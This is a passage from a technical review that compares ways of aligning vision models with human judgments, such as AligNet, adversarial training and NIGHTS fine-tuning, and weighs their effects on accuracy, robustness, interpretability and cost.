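Croce and colleagues also tested the metrics in a filter for pornographic images, where people have a reason to evade detection. The filter gives each new image the label of the most similar image in a collection of 1,500. The attacker knew the metric but not the collection, and could change each color value by up to 8 steps to make a pornographic image pass as safe. Under attack, the detection rate fell from 95.6% to 5.4% for DreamSim and from 92.2% to 75.0% for CLIP with FARE.

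Fine-tuning the FARE version of the filter on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments of appearance, slightly raised detection under attack, to 78.8%, but lowered detection on unaltered images to 85.0%.

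## Which approach does best on shared tests, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Most studies compare a method only with the model it started from. To choose between methods, it would help to train the same network with each one and run the same tests on every version. A table in the supplement to Muttenthaler and colleagues' AligNet article looks like such a comparison. It lists results, in percent, for several versions of ViT-B, the mid-sized Vision Transformer.

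| Version of ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.7 | 61.6 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary training, then AligNet | 77.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| Masked autoencoding | 83.6 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 68.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
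| SigLIP, then AligNet | 82.8 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

The AligNet version of the ordinary classifier scores higher than the adversarially trained one on everything except the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R, where it is about ten points behind. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that neither method is significantly better on average. CLIP does far better than both on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

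### Why the table can't settle the matter

Only the two AligNet rows are new measurements. The others come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 55 ImageNet models. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore did not start from the ordinary ViT-B in the first row. The 1.9-point ImageNet difference between that row and the AligNet row may also reflect differences in how the two teams trained their models, not just the effect of AligNet.

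The classifiers also differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each AligNet model and trained a linear classifier on its representations, whereas the survey's ordinary and adversarially trained networks had all their weights trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's row looks like a zero-shot result, which would explain why it has the lowest ImageNet score in the table but does well on unusual images. Training a classifier on ImageNet labels would probably raise CLIP's ImageNet score and might lower its scores on unusual images.

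The ImageNet-C column isn't comparable at all. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy there. They divide the model's error rate $E_j$ on each of the 15 types of corruption by the error rate of AlexNet, average the results and subtract the average from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j=1}^{15}\frac{E_j}{E_j^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

If AlexNet misclassifies 80% of the images under every type of corruption, the ordinary ViT-B's score of 34.3 means an error rate of 52.6%, or an accuracy of 47.4%. That is still 25 points below the 72.3 in the AligNet row, but AligNet training raised ImageNet-C scores by an average of only 1.8 points in before-and-after tests. The classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues started from probably already scored around 70, so most of the apparent gain must come from differences in how the two teams tested their models.

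The table also leaves out computed attacks, which adversarial training is meant to resist. Liu and colleagues attacked the models in their survey, and they recommend reporting a curve that shows how accuracy falls as the allowed change to an image grows, instead of a single score. To produce the curve, they search for the smallest change to each image that makes the model err. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether Transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different limits the studies set on the size of the change. Without such curves for AligNet models, nobody can tell how much resistance a user gives up by choosing AligNet over adversarial training.

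Muttenthaler and colleagues describe AligNet's robustness gains as comparable to those of state-of-the-art methods designed for this problem. That description overrates adversarial training, which was designed for a different problem and does worse than ordinary training on ImageNet-A. AligNet's results also reflect more than human judgments, since most of its few-shot gains come from its powerful teacher model.

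### Adversarial training on other networks

ViT-B is an unusually favorable case for adversarial training. The next table shows how five networks in Liu and colleagues' survey scored with ordinary training and with adversarial training. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white, sketch-like images of the thousand ImageNet classes.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-Sketch |
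|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 → 66.1 | 0.1 → 2.6 | 35.4 → 40.3 | 23.3 → 15.3 | 23.0 → 21.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 → 70.1 | 16.3 → 3.4 | 44.2 → 42.0 | 40.4 → 18.5 | 32.5 → 23.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 → 77.1 | 36.6 → 12.2 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 → 70.2 | 8.8 → 6.1 | 30.4 → 46.0 | 32.0 → 27.8 | 19.9 → 29.8 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 → 73.4 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 23.7 → 35.7 |

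Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points for ViT-B and 11.4 points for Wide ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by two-thirds. Average performance across the survey's ten test sets fell for all seven convolutional networks that the researchers trained both with and without adversarial training, but rose slightly for ViT-S and ViT-B.

The small Vision Transformers may have gained because they started low. A Transformer trained only on ImageNet tends to overfit, and the attacked images could work like extra training data. If so, a stronger starting model would benefit less, as ConvNeXt-B did.

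Adversarial training helped most clearly on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), where four of the five networks improved. Liu and colleagues confirm that it makes models rely more on shape, which a cartoon preserves while changing an object's texture. They conclude that the learned features still generalize poorly to most real-world shifts. Adversarial training therefore looks better than it should when judged only on ImageNet-R, and worse when judged only on ImageNet-A.

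### Data, size and pretraining

In the survey, the large Vision Transformer beat the mid-sized one on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A only when both had more data to learn from. With ordinary training on ImageNet, the large one scored 75.2% on ImageNet and 11.3% on ImageNet-A, against 75.8% and 11.4% for the mid-sized one. When the networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, the large one scored 85.8% and 56.1%, against 84.6% and 44.5%. Extra size did help ConvNeXt somewhat without extra data.

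Such gains are also possible without more data. Masked autoencoding used only ImageNet's own photographs and raised ViT-B's score on ImageNet-A by 26 points, to 37.7%, compared with an average gain of 5.6 points for AligNet. Better pretraining is therefore more effective for someone who only wants higher accuracy on difficult photographs. A user can also combine the two, although AligNet helps strong models less.

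### Agreement measures disagree with each other

Comparing the methods by their agreement with people is also difficult because different measures of agreement correlate only weakly. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein et al., 2024) compared 69 neural and behavioral measures from Brain-Score across 80 models. The average correlation between measures was 0.198, and some pairs correlated negatively, so a model could be among the most humanlike by one measure and among the least by another.

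They then added two measures that Brain-Score didn't include, odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS and agreement with the ClickMe maps of important image regions. Only 42 models had scores on every measure. Odd-one-out accuracy correlated more with measures based on the primary visual cortex, an early stage of vision, than with other behavioral measures or those based on the inferotemporal cortex. This is surprising because people mostly solve the odd-one-out task by meaning. ClickMe agreement did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

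That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Ahlert and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They tested so many pairs that they required a p-value below 0.0009. With 42 models, a correlation must be roughly 0.5 to meet that threshold.

Averaging the measures doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how one averages. Brain-Score takes the plain mean of a neural and a behavioral score. Behavioral scores explain 95% of the variance in this mean, and neural scores only 33%. The top two models overall ranked 71st and 75th on the neural measures. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each model's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at just 0.47 with the original. Claims that relate overall agreement to another quality, such as robustness, may therefore depend on the choice of average.

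These correlations describe existing models, and only before-and-after tests can show what happens to one kind of agreement when training improves another.

### What AligNet changes and what it leaves alone

AligNet's results differ sharply by kind of judgment. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the students with two sets of human similarity ratings, one for pairs of objects from different categories and one for pairs from the same category, such as two vegetables. The table shows the range of rank correlations across seven students.

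| Version | Between categories | Within a category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09–0.48 | 0.22–0.47 |
| Trained with the unaligned teacher | 0.39–0.45 | 0.42–0.49 |
| Trained with AligNet | 0.66–0.71 | 0.45–0.52 |

Replacing the unaligned teacher with the human-aligned one raised the correlation for pairs from different categories by 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the student. For pairs within a category, the change ranged from almost zero to 0.07. On average, about 70% of the students' improvement within categories also appeared with the unaligned teacher, so most of it came from what the teacher had learned without human alignment. The share varied, and CapPa got most of its gain from the human-aligned teacher.

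Judgments of visible distortion changed even less. Five students gained an average of 0.2 points on BAPPS, compared with 18 points on THINGS. The largest change on BAPPS was a 1.8-point gain for DINOv1 on the output of colorization algorithms. DINOv2 hardly changed in any group.

Muttenthaler and colleagues see this as a sign that AligNet doesn't seriously damage other kinds of perceptual judgment. But they tested only the first five layers of each network, following the original BAPPS study. AligNet's loss applies to the final representation, and in ViT-B the reorganization grew stronger in later layers. The test shows that the early layers still register distortions about as well as before, but it provides little evidence about comparisons that use the final representation.

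Changing the training images can also increase one kind of agreement with people while reducing another. Inception v3, a convolutional network, matched people on 45.9% of the coarse triplets in Levels when trained on Ecoset and 36.1% when trained on ImageNet. On class-boundary triplets, it matched them on 70.4% with Ecoset and 82.3% with ImageNet. Ecoset has about as many images as ImageNet but only 565 classes. Training on fewer, broader classes may improve agreement on broad groupings but reduce it on finer boundaries, although the other three networks tested didn't all follow this pattern.

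### Are human-aligned models easier to understand?

Colin, Oliver and Serre used six Vision Transformers to test the common hope that a model that groups images as people do will also have features that people can understand (*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*). They broke down each model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. For each feature, participants saw photographs that activate it strongly, heatmaps of where it responds in them, and an image generated to activate it. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph.

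The score depends on the heatmap value at the clicked point. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a longer study of the same six models, gives the formula. If $p$ is the share of the heatmap's values that are no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

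If 70% of the values are no higher than the average, a click at the 91st percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85. A click on an average point always scores 0.5, so features that respond to large areas aren't automatically easier to find.

The table combines these results with those of a second experiment, in which *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same procedure on a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on NIGHTS. All figures are percentages.

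| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement on NIGHTS | Agreement on THINGS | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S classifier | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 | 80.3 |
| ViT-B classifier | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 | 86.0 |
| CLIP | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| DINOv3 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 | 80.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 77.0 | 95.5 | Not reported | 86.8 |

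Among the six original models, interpretability correlated at 0.84 with agreement on THINGS (p = 0.04) but not significantly with agreement on NIGHTS or with accuracy. Colin and colleagues conclude that people understand features better when a model's broad categories resemble their own. But six models is a very small sample, and the longer study tested several kinds of agreement against three measures of interpretability, so one or two correlations this significant could arise by chance. In that study, the corresponding correlations for the coarse triplets in Levels were positive but not significant.

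The ranking on THINGS is also in doubt. In this table, the ViT-B classifier agrees with people more than DINOv2 does. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the reverse, with 34.9% for their ViT-B classifier and 51.2% for DINOv2. The two teams may have used different weights for the same design, different layers or different similarity formulas. Four of the designs appear in both studies, and replacing their THINGS scores with those of Muttenthaler and colleagues reverses the relationship between agreement with people and interpretability. From most to least interpretable features, the four are ViT-B, ViT-S, SigLIP and DINOv2, and with the replaced scores this is also their order from least to most agreement.

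The fine-tuned DINOv2 is better evidence, because it shows what happens when training changes one model. Fine-tuning raised its interpretability by about 16 points, making it significantly more interpretable than both the original DINOv2 and DINOv3. The missing correlation between NIGHTS scores and interpretability is only weak evidence against this, because the six original models all scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on NIGHTS, too narrow a range to detect much of a relationship.

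The features may have become clearer because fine-tuning on NIGHTS made them more local, rather than because the model agreed more closely with people. Colin and colleagues observed that the features responded to smaller, more confined areas after fine-tuning. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, this property, called locality, was the strongest predictor of interpretability, with a correlation of 0.91. Repeating the fine-tuning with scrambled human choices would test this explanation. Agreement with people about which image regions matter did not predict interpretability, so there is no evidence yet that harmonizing a network would make its features easier to understand.

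The ordinary ViT-B classifier scored 86.0 for interpretability without training on human judgments, almost the same as the fine-tuned DINOv2, and was 1.9 points more accurate on ImageNet. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* suggests training the less interpretable models on odd-one-out choices to improve them. Researchers could test this directly with the public AligNet models.

### The price of agreeing about appearance

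Fine-tuning on NIGHTS lowered DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84% to 77%. Sundaram and colleagues found that DINOv2 lost less, two points on average, on seven other datasets of natural images. ImageNet requires a model to tell a thousand classes apart, many of them dog breeds, and Colin and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model's more local features lose some of the wider context that helps distinguish them.

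When Croce and colleagues trained a CLIP model adversarially with ImageNet labels, it lost about five points on ImageNet, gained five points of agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS and became resistant to attacks. DINOv2 lost seven points of accuracy and gained nearly nine on NIGHTS. The models and classifiers differ, so these figures don't show how much accuracy must be given up for a given gain in agreement. But they suggest adversarial training is worth considering even when the aim is to match human judgments of appearance, especially if someone might try to fool the system.

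DINOv3, which was not trained on human judgments, agreed with people on NIGHTS one percentage point more often than DINOv2 and had nearly the same accuracy.

### Labels and computing

Adversarial training needs no human data beyond ordinary labels, and some versions need no labels. The direct methods depend on large collections of human judgments, but most of these, including THINGS and NIGHTS, are public and free to reuse. The expense of collecting new judgments matters for images that the existing collections don't cover, such as medical scans.

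Participants in the Levels study received £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus for judging 330 triplets in about 45 minutes, or about 2.6 pence per answer. At this rate, one answer for each of 100,000 triplets would cost about £2,600, and five answers each about £13,000. A collection as large as THINGS would cost about £120,000. These estimates leave out the recruitment platform's fees and the 7% of participants whose data the researchers discarded. Experts such as radiologists would charge far more.

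The number of labels is a poor measure of the effort needed to produce them. NIGHTS contains only a fifth of the triplets its makers started with, and each ClickMe map took several seconds to paint.

A linear transformation requires the least computing. The one in AligNet's teacher takes less computing to fit than the gLocal transform because it uses only the images in THINGS. On Levels, the teacher's transformation predicted people's choices, disagreements and response times at least as well as gLocal did. The full AligNet method requires more computing because it also runs the teacher on the ImageNet photographs and then fine-tunes the whole student, but this is still far less than pretraining requires.

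Liu and colleagues used three attack steps instead of seven for adversarial training, which cut the computation from about eight times that of ordinary training to about four times. Adversarial training still took so much computation that they used it on only four families of networks. Starting from a pretrained model made the training faster.

None of these methods makes the finished network slower. DreamSim takes more computation to run than a single model, but only because it combines three models.

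### The approaches compared

The table shows how each approach changes a model relative to that approach's usual starting point. The starting points differ, so entries in the same row can't be used to rank the methods. "Untested" means the studies compared here don't report a result.

| Measure | More data and larger models | Adversarial training | gLocal transform | AligNet | Fine-tuning on NIGHTS | Neural harmonizer |
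|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Higher, mainly with more data | Lower, by 2.4 to 11.4 points in the five networks above | Untested | Slightly higher | Lower | Same or slightly higher |
| Few-shot accuracy | Higher | Untested | Slightly higher for CLIP, often lower for ImageNet classifiers | Higher, mostly because of the teacher | Untested | Untested |
| Distribution shift | Much better | Better on drawings, usually worse on difficult photographs | Better on new members of broad categories | Better on broad categories and difficult photographs | Mostly untested | Untested |
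| Computed attacks | Almost no resistance | Strong resistance | Untested | Untested | Almost no resistance | Some resistance to short attacks |
| Agreement on meaning (THINGS) | Better with more data, not with size alone | Little change | Much better | Much better | Usually worse | Untested |
| Agreement on appearance (NIGHTS) | Little difference between models | Better | Untested | Untested | Much better | Untested |
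| Agreement on distortions | Worse in larger models | Better | Untested | Almost unchanged in early layers | Slightly better | Untested |
| Agreement on image regions (ClickMe) | Worse in the most accurate models | High in one network | Untested | Untested | Untested | Much better |
| Human judgments needed | None | None | 4.7 million choices | The same 4.7 million choices | 20,019 triplets with at least six answers each | 472,946 maps |
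| Computing for training | Highest | About four to eight times ordinary training | Lowest | Moderate: labeling by the teacher, then full fine-tuning | Low: under 1% of the weights | Ordinary training plus a second differentiation |
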